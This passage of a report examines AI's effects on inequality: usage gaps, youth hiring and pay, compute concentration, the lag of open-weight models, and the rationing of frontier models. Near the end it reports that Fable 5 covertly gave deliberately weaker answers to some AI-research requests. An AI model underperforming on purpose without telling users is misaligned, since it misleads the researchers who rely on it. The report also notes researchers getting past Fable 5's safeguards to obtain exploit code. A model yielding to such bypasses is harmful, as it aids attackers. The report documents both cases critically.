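Surveys of individual workers avoid the problem of household size and also find large gaps. The *Financial Times* and the polling company Focaldata surveyed about 4,100 British and American workers in February and March 2026. More than 60% of the highest earners used AI daily, compared with 16% of lower earners, according to the newspaper's *High earners race ahead on AI as workplace divide widens*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports a similar divide by education in March 2026.

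| Measure of use | Higher group | Lower group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone in the household, past two months | 77% (income of $150,000 or more) | 40% (under $25,000) | 1.9 |
| Workers who have used AI to interpret, translate or summarise | 46% (bachelor's degree or higher) | 16% (high-school diploma or less) | 2.9 |
| Workers who use AI daily | Over 60% (highest earners) | 16% (lower earners) | Over 3.7 |

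The gap is wider for use at work than for any use at home, though the surveys group people differently. Education made less difference to recent use among workers who had already used AI on the job. In the week before the March survey, 75% of those with a degree had used it, compared with 59% of those with a high-school diploma or less.

Estimates of total use depend heavily on what the survey asks. The Census Bureau found that 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks, but its examples of AI included voice recognition. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a Federal Reserve survey from October 2025 asked about generative AI and found that one in four workers used it on the job. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that only 17% to 20% of American businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, but that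 figure counts every business equally, whatever its size.

### When unequal use outweighs levelling

A tool that helps weaker workers most can still widen the overall gap if they use it less than stronger workers do. In the 2023 Boston Consulting Group experiment with GPT-4, the weaker half of consultants improved by 43% and the stronger half by 17%. Suppose a lower-paid worker produces 100 units without AI and a higher-paid worker produces 200. The table applies the 43% gain to lower-paid workers who use AI and the 17% gain to higher-paid workers who use it, and leaves everyone else's output unchanged.

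| Share using AI (lower-paid, higher-paid) | Lower-paid average | Higher-paid average | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 200 | 2.00 | 100 |
| Everybody | 143 | 234 | 1.64 | 91 |
| 40% and 77%, as in the household survey | 117 | 226 | 1.93 | 109 |
| 16% and 60%, as with daily use | 107 | 220 | 2.06 | 114 |

If everyone uses AI, both the relative and the absolute gap shrink. With the household survey's figures, the relative gap still shrinks slightly, but the absolute gap grows. With the figures for daily use, both gaps grow. In this example, the absolute gap widens once higher-paid people are about 1.3 times as likely as lower-paid people to use AI, and the relative gap widens once they are more than about 2.5 times as likely, because 43% is about 2.5 times 17%.

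The gains are those of well-paid consultants at a single firm, so gains across the income scale may be quite different. Bailey reports that 53% of AI users in the Census survey's top income group felt it made them more productive, compared with 30% in the bottom group. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but if higher earners do gain more from each use, the gap would widen even if everyone used AI equally.

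The Financial Times poll found that use differed mainly between occupations. Junior lawyers used AI about as much as senior ones, and the same was true of accountants and software developers. All of them used it far more than people in lower-paid occupations in the same industries. According to the Financial Times' *Will AI widen inequality between workers?*, performance gaps among lawyers could therefore narrow much as the experiments suggest, while lawyers as a group pull further ahead of cleaners.

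The economist Ioana Marinescu told the newspaper that people who use AI heavily might benefit now but lose out later, because heavy use may be a sign that AI could eventually replace them.

### Whether the gap in use is closing

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey told the Financial Times that personal computers produced a similar divide, which evened out as they became widespread. He would worry more if the AI gap took a decade or two to close, because people who start late could miss out on years of higher earnings.

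Employers can speed up adoption. In the Financial Times poll, company training was the strongest driver of AI use at work, but only 14% of workers had received any formal training. Imas cites a survey in which 82% of employees whose leaders supported AI used it regularly, compared with 41% of those whose leaders did not. AI may also be more useful at the companies whose leaders encourage it, so their support probably explains only some of the difference.

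Giving workers access to AI doesn't ensure that they use it. Imas describes a study by Chen and Stratton of software engineers at 500 firms, in which only about half had started using AI coding tools 18 months after their employer bought them. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers who adopted ChatGPT were already earning more than non-adopters before it existed. ChatGPT couldn't have caused that earlier difference, so simply comparing users' and non-users' pay would overstate its effect.

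The gap between countries in Claude use has widened slightly. For its Economic Index report *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) calculated Claude use per working-age person in each country and added up the national figures. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of that total in February 2026, up from 45% in Anthropic's earlier data. If 150 countries all had the same use per person, any 20 of them would account for 13%.

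Within the United States, by contrast, the top five states' share fell from 30% to 24% between August 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic estimates that at that pace, states would reach roughly equal use per person in five to nine years, compared with its previous estimate of two to five. These figures cover only Claude, so they would not show rapid adoption of another company's model in a particular country.

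### Practice or a different kind of user

Even if everyone used AI, people who had used it longer might get more from it. Using conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026, Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with other users. Anthropic used Claude to judge whether each conversation had succeeded.

People who had used Claude for longer succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, partly because they brought it different work. When Anthropic compared people making the same narrow kind of request, such as a financial analysis of a particular company, the difference shrank to about 3 points. It was about 4 points when Anthropic also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country.

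Learning is one explanation. People who had used Claude longer were more likely to go back and forth with it and less likely to hand over a whole task with one instruction, a habit they may have learned through practice. But people who signed up early may already have been more technical. Comparing people on the same task doesn't remove this difference, because a programmer and a florist can ask for the same spreadsheet and one may describe it much more clearly.

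Dropouts could also produce the result. Suppose 100 people sign up, and half succeed 60% of the time and the other half 40%. If half of the less successful group give up, the average rises from 50% to 53% even though nobody has improved, an increase about as large as the difference Anthropic found within tasks.

Anthropic could separate these explanations by following people from their first week, including those who later leave, and comparing their progress with that of new users on the same dates. The comparison is necessary because Claude also improves.

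How long any inequality would last depends on why early users do better. If practice explains their advantage, late starters can catch up, and a six-month lead will matter less after several years. But if early users were already better at this kind of work, time alone won't close the gap. Anthropic warns that the advantage could deepen inequality in the labour market, because its early adopters tend to use AI for high-skill tasks. A difference of 3 to 5 points is small, though, compared with the differences in who uses AI at all.

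### Young workers' jobs

The most detailed American evidence on hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used payroll records from ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026. Using GPT-4 ratings, they ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, then compared the most exposed two-fifths with the rest.

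Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the others. This left young people's employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The share of young workers leaving their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

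Employment growth also varied with how people used AI. Using Anthropic's data on Claude use, Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to Claude (automation) from those where they mainly work with it (complementary use). Each standard deviation of exposure to automation was associated with about 10% lower employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds and 4% among those aged 26 to 30, with no clear effect at most older ages. Complementary use was associated with slightly higher growth among workers over 40. Interest rates or a general slump in technology hiring wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, and the decline among the young remained when the researchers left out technology firms and computer occupations.

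The researchers don't claim that AI caused the decline, with good reason. Young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9. Something else may have hurt graduate jobs, such as the pandemic's disruption of education. Or AI may affect graduate jobs more because it is good at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, adjusting for education removes some of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

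The pandemic also complicates the timing, because exposed occupations boomed in 2020. They have since fallen behind by roughly 30 points, but 13 of those points only reverse that boom. The result also may not hold for the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in a national Census survey, which is within the margin of error. The two sources agreed closely in professional, information and financial services, and disagreed most in education, health and public administration.

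The French Treasury also notes an apparent slowdown in young workers' employment that could be linked to AI. It adds that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, because too little time has passed and firms still make only modest use of it. According to Gizmodo, an Irish government report found that employers had adjusted mainly through hiring rather than by displacing existing staff. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain.

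A weak job market may explain part of the fall in youth hiring. In the ADP data, hiring rates have dropped since 2022 for both older and younger workers, in both more and less exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare these occupations to remove any decline common to both. A general hiring freeze could still hurt exposed occupations more, since more of their workers start at 22 or later, after college. But the researchers found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree.

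### Why helping juniors can reduce demand for them

Young workers' employment declined in customer support, where an early experiment found that AI helped novices most. An employer can benefit when AI improves novices' work and still want to employ fewer novices.

Suppose a support centre has ten experts who each close 8 cases a day and ten novices who each close 4, for a total of 120. AI raises each novice's output to 6 and doesn't change the experts', so an expert now closes a third more cases than a novice instead of twice as many. If customers still bring 120 cases a day, the experts close 80 and the centre needs only seven novices for the other 40. It can cut the other three jobs without dismissing anyone, by not replacing novices who leave. To keep all ten novices busy, it would need 140 cases a day, or 17% more.

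But the centre could cut experts instead. A novice paid $100 a day used to cost $25 a case and now costs about $17, while an expert paid $160 a day still costs $20. In this example, levelling makes novices cheaper per case than experts, which is why people who expect AI to spread opportunity expect more demand for novices. The centre would still cut novices if experts are costly to dismiss or handle cases that novices with AI can't. Novices also lose out if the centre adjusts only by hiring less, because most new hires are novices.

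The employer may also have a third option, which is to have an expert direct an AI agent instead of hiring a novice who uses an assistant. If the agent costs less, the novice can improve a great deal and still not get the job.

AI can also make training less worthwhile for employers. Suppose a law firm pays a trainee $50,000 and gets $40,000 worth of routine work in the first year. It accepts the $10,000 loss because it wants an experienced lawyer later. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, hiring the trainee costs $45,000 more than using AI. The firm may still need experienced lawyers in ten years, but it can hope that a competitor will train them, and if every firm does this, there will be too few experienced lawyers.

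The payroll data can't distinguish between these possible mechanisms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour an explanation close to the last two, in which AI takes over the routine, easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring beginners and makes experienced staff more productive. In their data, young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formally taught knowledge, while older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on experience. The first pattern is no longer statistically significant once they allow for education, but the second remains.

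### Pay

Economic models differ on whether AI will narrow or widen wage gaps, and so far there is little sign of either in American pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay grew at similar rates in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits was not obviously related to exposure.

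The European Central Bank also examined American occupations. According to thenote.app's *AI and the US labour market*, it found that from 2019 to 2025 AI widened the gap in job growth between occupations at high and low risk of replacement, but that wages did not diverge. But the 39-country study of job advertisements that Hosseini and Lichtinger cite did find an effect on advertised wages.

The American results don't rule out an effect of AI on pay. Employers rarely cut salaries, so they may reduce hiring first and limit raises later. ADP's base pay also leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations most exposed to AI. And if a firm stops hiring its lowest-paid beginners, average pay can rise even if nobody gets a raise.

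If levelling were reaching pay within occupations, beginners' wages in exposed jobs should be catching up with those of older colleagues. In their payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in pay trends by age. Software developers were a partial exception. Pay for 22- to 25-year-olds grew somewhat faster than for older developers after ChatGPT's release, but the difference had narrowed by the end of the data. The faster growth may also have arisen because firms stopped hiring lower-paid beginners. Age is only a rough substitute for ability, and the study didn't compare the pay of stronger and weaker performers in the same job, so it can't establish whether novices whose work improves with AI get raises.

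Labour's share of income can also fall while everyone's salary stays the same. Suppose a firm sells $10 million of services a year and pays 100 workers $60,000 each, so labour receives 60% of its revenue. The firm stops replacing people who leave until 89 workers remain, and uses AI to keep its output the same. Labour's share is now 53%. The $660,000 that the firm no longer pays in wages goes to its AI provider, its owners or its customers. Studies of base pay would not detect this shift, because they don't track the money a firm saves when it leaves a job empty.

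## Whether competition and open models keep control from concentrating

The firm that saves $660,000 a year by leaving jobs empty is more likely to keep the money if it can choose among several AI providers. Competition limits what each provider can charge and makes it harder for any of them to dictate terms, because customers can leave.

### The case that control is spreading

People who think control is spreading point to competition among AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others sell models that do similar work, so each has to watch the others' prices, and a customer who dislikes one provider's terms can go to another. If all the providers became unreasonable, the customer could use an open-weight model that is only slightly worse than the best. A developer can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

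Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. For models that reason step by step before answering, it took 8.5 months, from September 2024 to May 2025. For agents, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot matched Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. They conclude that catching up takes half as long in each new era.

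Their results are less striking for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests. Open models took six months to match it, only about 30% less time than in the previous era. Matching the first model of an era also doesn't mean matching the newest one, since OpenAI and Anthropic have released a new model every 51 days on average in the agent era.

Cloutier and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the AI industry, and their article advertises the firm's financial model of OpenAI and Anthropic. An employee of Prime Intellect, which builds open models, helped them choose the tests.

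Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, made a different argument for openness in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026). Konwinski thinks a few private companies already decide who can work at the frontier, partly because training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars. The internet could have gone the same way, but researchers kept its basic protocols open, so anyone could build on them without permission. Konwinski wants a "research commons" that would give scientists from many institutions frontier-scale compute, paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies. Konwinski is helping to organise this commons and so has an interest in seeing it funded.

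The essay therefore supports only part of the optimistic case. Konwinski believes openness could spread control, but doesn't believe competition among today's companies is doing so. Konwinski also expects even a well-funded commons to have less money than the largest laboratories.

### Who owns the compute

The research group Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

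To get these figures, Epoch AI first estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have supplied. It then divides the chips among owners, using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. Finally, it compares the maximum number of simple calculations each chip can do per second with that of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A chip that can do 2.5 times as many counts as 2.5 H100s.

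The conversion ignores differences in memory and software, so two chips with the same rating may run a model at different speeds. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training. The Chinese figure also leaves out smuggled chips and any foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Smuggling probably makes little difference, because Epoch AI cites an estimate of just over 100,000 smuggled chips in 2024, about half a percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

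As the hyperscalers' share of the world's compute grew in 2025, the other owners' share fell from 37% to 29%, but the total stock tripled, so the other owners' compute still more than doubled. If Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle own similar amounts, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the usual measure of concentration, is about 1,200 for compute ownership, well below the 1,800 threshold for high concentration. Five large owners can compete hard to rent out compute. But four of the five are major cloud companies, and a new model developer that needs a very large amount of compute quickly has few other places to get it.

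### Who uses it

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so the companies that own the most compute are not always the ones using it to build frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute these two and three other leading developers used at the end of 2025. OpenAI had disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts of power, enough for chips equal to about 1.7 million H100s. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then, perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation, so OpenAI's share of operating compute was 10% to 15%.

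By similar but rougher estimates, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's working compute, and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta used about 15%. The five leading developers therefore probably used less than half. Much of the rest is already used to choose posts and advertisements on social media, run smaller companies' models, or generate images and video, so it isn't free for challengers to use.

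The leading developers' share may also grow quickly. Epoch AI offers a deliberately simple illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their use every year while the world total triples. After *n* years their share is

20% × (4/3)^*n*

which doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. Epoch AI doesn't expect this to continue for long without enormous economic growth, because the two companies would run out of other people's compute to take over. But they hadn't slowed down by November 2026, when Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put the annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

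The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Smaller companies, including those that host open-weight models, have to pay the higher price too.

### How far behind open models are

The size of the lag depends on the test. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes an open model's score on a general index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. Epoch AI averages the lag on its own general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the British government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* use only cybersecurity tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests, whose questions anyone can see, with private ones.

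| Measured by | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model (Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American one (Amazon's Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
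| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. The lag is longer on private tests, probably because developers can train on problems that closely resemble the public ones. Cloutier and colleagues found that an earlier model, Kimi K3, outscored Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

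These figures all count from the day a closed model became available to customers, but its developer could use it earlier. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI finished GPT-4's training 218 days before releasing it. They put the comparable delay for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable at about 114 days. If Fable 5.1 had a similar delay, Anthropic could use it about 178 days before the public could download a model that matches it, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

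The lag might not stay this short, because open developers learn partly from closed models, for example by distillation (training one model on another's answers). Konwinski criticises Anthropic for a policy that let it secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competitor. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but if a provider kept its best model to itself, competitors would have no answers from that model to train on.

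### What a short lag is worth

A three-month lag matters little to someone whose task the older model already does well. In the earlier example, a person's work is worth $100 a day without AI and $200 with it, so a sole supplier could charge up to $100. Suppose an open model makes the same work worth $190 and costs $5 a day to run. The person would keep $185 by using it, so the best closed provider could charge no more than $15. If that provider cut the person off, they would lose at most $15 a day.

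Between competitors, however, a small difference in ability can decide the result. Two companies may bid for the same contract, and the slightly better bid wins all of it. An attacker and a defender may both be searching a program for the same flaw. In these cases, the lead is valuable because others don't have it.

The best evidence comes from cybersecurity. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, only to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later anyone could download a model with similar abilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Uren (2026), writing on the website Lawfare in June, had already argued that open models made the debate over restricting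 Mythos pointless. That is right about the long run. But Mythos gave the defenders five months in which to find flaws first, and an attacker with the same lead could have done a great deal of damage. (Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and benefits if people think open models are dangerous.)

The same lag in time also produces a bigger gap in ability when progress speeds up. If ability doubles every year, a three-month lead makes the leader about 1.2 times as capable as its follower. If it doubles every four months, the same lead makes the leader about 1.7 times as capable. Leaders could lengthen their lead by using their best models to develop the next ones sooner. Open models could then keep improving rapidly for users while their developers fell further behind the leaders.

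### Free to download, expensive to run

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even at half a byte each, they need 1.5 terabytes of memory, about as much as 19 H100s have in total. Almost nobody has that much at home, so most people who use the model will pay a company to run it.

They still gain some independence, because many companies can host the same model. If one raises its price or refuses a customer, another can offer the same product, which isn't true of Claude or ChatGPT. The hosting market is large. Cloutier and colleagues report that one host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day in August 2026, twice as many as OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. The two dates are nearly five months apart in a fast-growing market, so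 this doesn't establish that Fireworks is larger. All hosts need chips, and the hyperscalers own most of them, so open weights weaken the model developers' control much more than the compute owners'.

Smaller open models can free people from dependence on both model developers and cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in August 2025, models that ran on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. If that still holds, someone with a good home computer can own a model roughly as good as the best ones sold last year, and neither a model developer nor a cloud company can take it away. That would meet the conditions that make a calculator safe to rely on, though only for work that doesn't need the latest model.

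Access to future open models is less certain than access to existing ones, because it depends on companies choosing to release them. The best American open model, Ergo, comes from Amazon, which is also a major seller of compute. Amazon can't recall the copies people have downloaded, but it can decide not to release the next version. A broader group of developers, such as the members of Konwinski's commons, would make the supply of open models less dependent on a few companies' plans.

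### The same model in very different amounts

People with access to the same model can use very different amounts of it. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In mid-August, the median was just over $600 and the 90th percentile was more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median's fourfold rise in two months fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

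Etzioni puts the price of access to a frontier model at $20 a month, so one day of the researcher's use, at $2,400, costs as much as ten years of access. Over a month of 21 working days, the researcher's use costs about 2,500 times as much as the subscription.

That ratio exaggerates the difference in use. OpenAI pays only the cost of running its own models, not list prices. Subscribers don't pay list prices either, and someone who uses a $20 subscription heavily might get $200 worth of AI from it, which would cut the ratio to about 250. Spending also depends on the model a person chooses, since one provider can charge twice as much as another for the same number of tokens. And some of the agents' work is useless. OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor judgement in research.

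Measuring AI use by how long agents run avoids the problem of prices. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days for every day an OpenAI researcher worked. For more than two-thirds of researchers, the highest number of agents running at once each day averaged at least four. Such use is less common outside the company. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that just over 10% of people using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, managed three or more agents at once at some point in a week. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that the gap in AI output per user between the heaviest-using firms and the rest is also growing.

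How much this matters depends on what people gain from extra use. If each tenfold increase in use adds the same amount to a person's output, using 2,500 times as much adds only about 3.4 times that amount. If output rises in proportion to use, the heavier user produces 2,500 times as much. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that recent training methods improve models mainly by letting them use longer reasoning well, which someone has to pay for on every task. If Ord is right, people with bigger budgets can get better answers from the same model. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast, so a result that is expensive today should soon be cheap. Heavy users would then stay ahead only on the newest and hardest tasks, much as closed models stay ahead of open ones.

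This is a problem for Chen and Meng's additive model, which assumes that AI contributes the same amount to everyone. A person with one assistant and a person with a team of agents running all night don't get the same contribution, even if both use the same model. Mink, of The Rundown AI, adds that employees of the leading laboratories have large budgets and early access, so they can develop good ways of working with a model before anyone else has it.

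### Prices, switching and market shares

Prices provide good evidence of competition. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale in October 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same, and Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much. On one widely used index, Kimi scored 55 and Opus 5.5 scored 58. Anthropic can evidently charge double for a model that scores slightly better on tests, so competition limits prices without making them equal.

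Falling prices don't prove that providers lack market power, because a monopolist whose costs are falling may also cut its prices. The cost of a task can fall even while compute gets more expensive. If a better model needs a tenth as much computing for the same work, and chips cost 30% more to rent, the cost still drops by 87%. Providers' profit margins are a better test, but companies may be pricing low for now to win customers, as Growiec and colleagues suggest.

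Switching between AI models can be very easy. Willison tried Kimi with a tool built for OpenAI's format by changing the web address, the access key and the model name. Ordinary users also seem willing to try alternatives. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that people are increasingly using different models and products.

Switching models is harder for a company that has built an application around one. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) notes that when OpenAI changed how developers reached GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly changes. Switching may also be harder with agents, because they come with software that connects the model to a person's files and tools. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable to Kimi K3 partly because of that software.

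Brookings also cites research that found closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, even though open models were often cheaper and increasingly comparable. Closed models therefore earned about six times as much as open ones for the same amount of use (96/80 compared with 4/20). Brookings, which published the commentary in January 2026 and favours rules to keep AI markets open, blames lock-in. But customers may simply have thought closed models were worth more. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, says many people still pay for the most intelligent model because it keeps making new tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". New customers have no old applications to rebuild, so if they also choose closed models, quality matters more than lock-in.

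The figures also predate the open models of summer 2026, which Cloutier and colleagues consider the first to do much economically valuable work, so open models may have a larger share by now. The leading companies have also changed places quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which would be unlikely if OpenAI's dominance were secure. Cloutier and colleagues still call the result a "duopoly", however, and a market with two dominant companies is only slightly less concentrated than a market with one.

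The evidence for competition is strong for ordinary tasks where users can switch easily, but much weaker for compute and the newest abilities. A customer may have ten models to choose from for writing letters but only two or three for a difficult research problem.

### Which facts would show control dispersing

The clearest sign that control of compute is spreading would be a fall in the five hyperscalers' share, with the gains going to owners who rent to anyone. A fall caused by OpenAI or Anthropic building their own data centres wouldn't count, because the same companies would then control both the models and the compute.

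Open models' lag behind closed ones would have to shrink on private tests and in cybersecurity as well as on the general indexes. It would also have to stay short if closed developers made their models harder to copy. Otherwise, open models' progress depends on the companies they are supposed to restrain. More developers able to pay for a frontier-scale training run would be better evidence of competition than more models from the same few developers.

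Customers' behaviour when a provider raises prices or withdraws a model would reveal more than surveys of how many products they use. If most moved their work within days and lost little by it, the provider had little power over them. Windsurf's users could choose other companies' models in 2025, but a customer who now relies on a team of agents has more to move. (Several providers might also restrict a model together, or a government might order them to, and then switching among them would not help.)

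Finally, open models would need to take a growing share of revenue as well as use, especially on difficult work, and people outside the leading laboratories would need to afford enough AI to compete with those inside. A new company at the top of the rankings would satisfy none of these conditions if it rented computing power from the same hyperscalers and kept its best model to itself.

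## Who can ration or withdraw the strongest models

Competition lets customers choose among the models that companies are willing and allowed to sell. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both kept their strongest models from most customers, at least for a time, and the United States government intervened to limit who could use a model at each company.

### Chosen users

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, the model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself, only to organisations it had selected for a programme called Project Glasswing. These included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco, Broadcom, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, according to The Star's *Latest Anthropic AI model finds cracks in software defences* (2026). Mythos found a flaw in video software that the software's makers had tested more than five million times.

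Starting with very large companies made sense because their software runs on most of the world's computers. One repair by Microsoft or Apple can protect hundreds of millions of people. But smaller companies had to ask for access, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it. By early June, more than 200 companies and governments had received access.

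OpenAI also vetted security researchers before giving them models with fewer restrictions. Any company that vets applicants is choosing who gets an advantage, although OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters in April that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Anyone could use Fable 5, but only Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users see a notice when this happens. Anthropic said at the launch that it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless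 requests. The rate varies widely between users, from a novelist who might never trigger a classifier to a biologist who might trigger one every day.

### Worse answers without notice

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that gave users weaker help with some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling them. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document. AI researchers objected, and on 10 June, a day after the launch, Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Fortune (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

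*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a longer statement in which Anthropic gave its reasons. According to the statement, people can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can target fewer requests, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

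That is an advantage, but hidden safeguards can also harm users in ways they can't detect. Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to help test a new training method and gets deliberately poor code. The test fails, and the researcher abandons a good idea. If the researcher had been told about the safeguard, they would have tried another model.

Anthropic kept the restriction but now visibly sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8. It says that its terms forbid customers to build competing AI systems, and that it doesn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a particular refusal is meant to protect Anthropic's business or national security.

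Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule, under which the laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else could. This rule would let others catch up without letting the leader pull further ahead, though each new leader would have to accept it too. Konwinski objected less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make the decision, an objection that would apply even if the policy were sensible.

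### The shutdown in June

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

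*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The controls could also cover indirect use. For example, if a Chicago company's sales software automatically sent questions to Fable 5, the company had to consider whether any of its foreign employees used that software.

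According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company later explained that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

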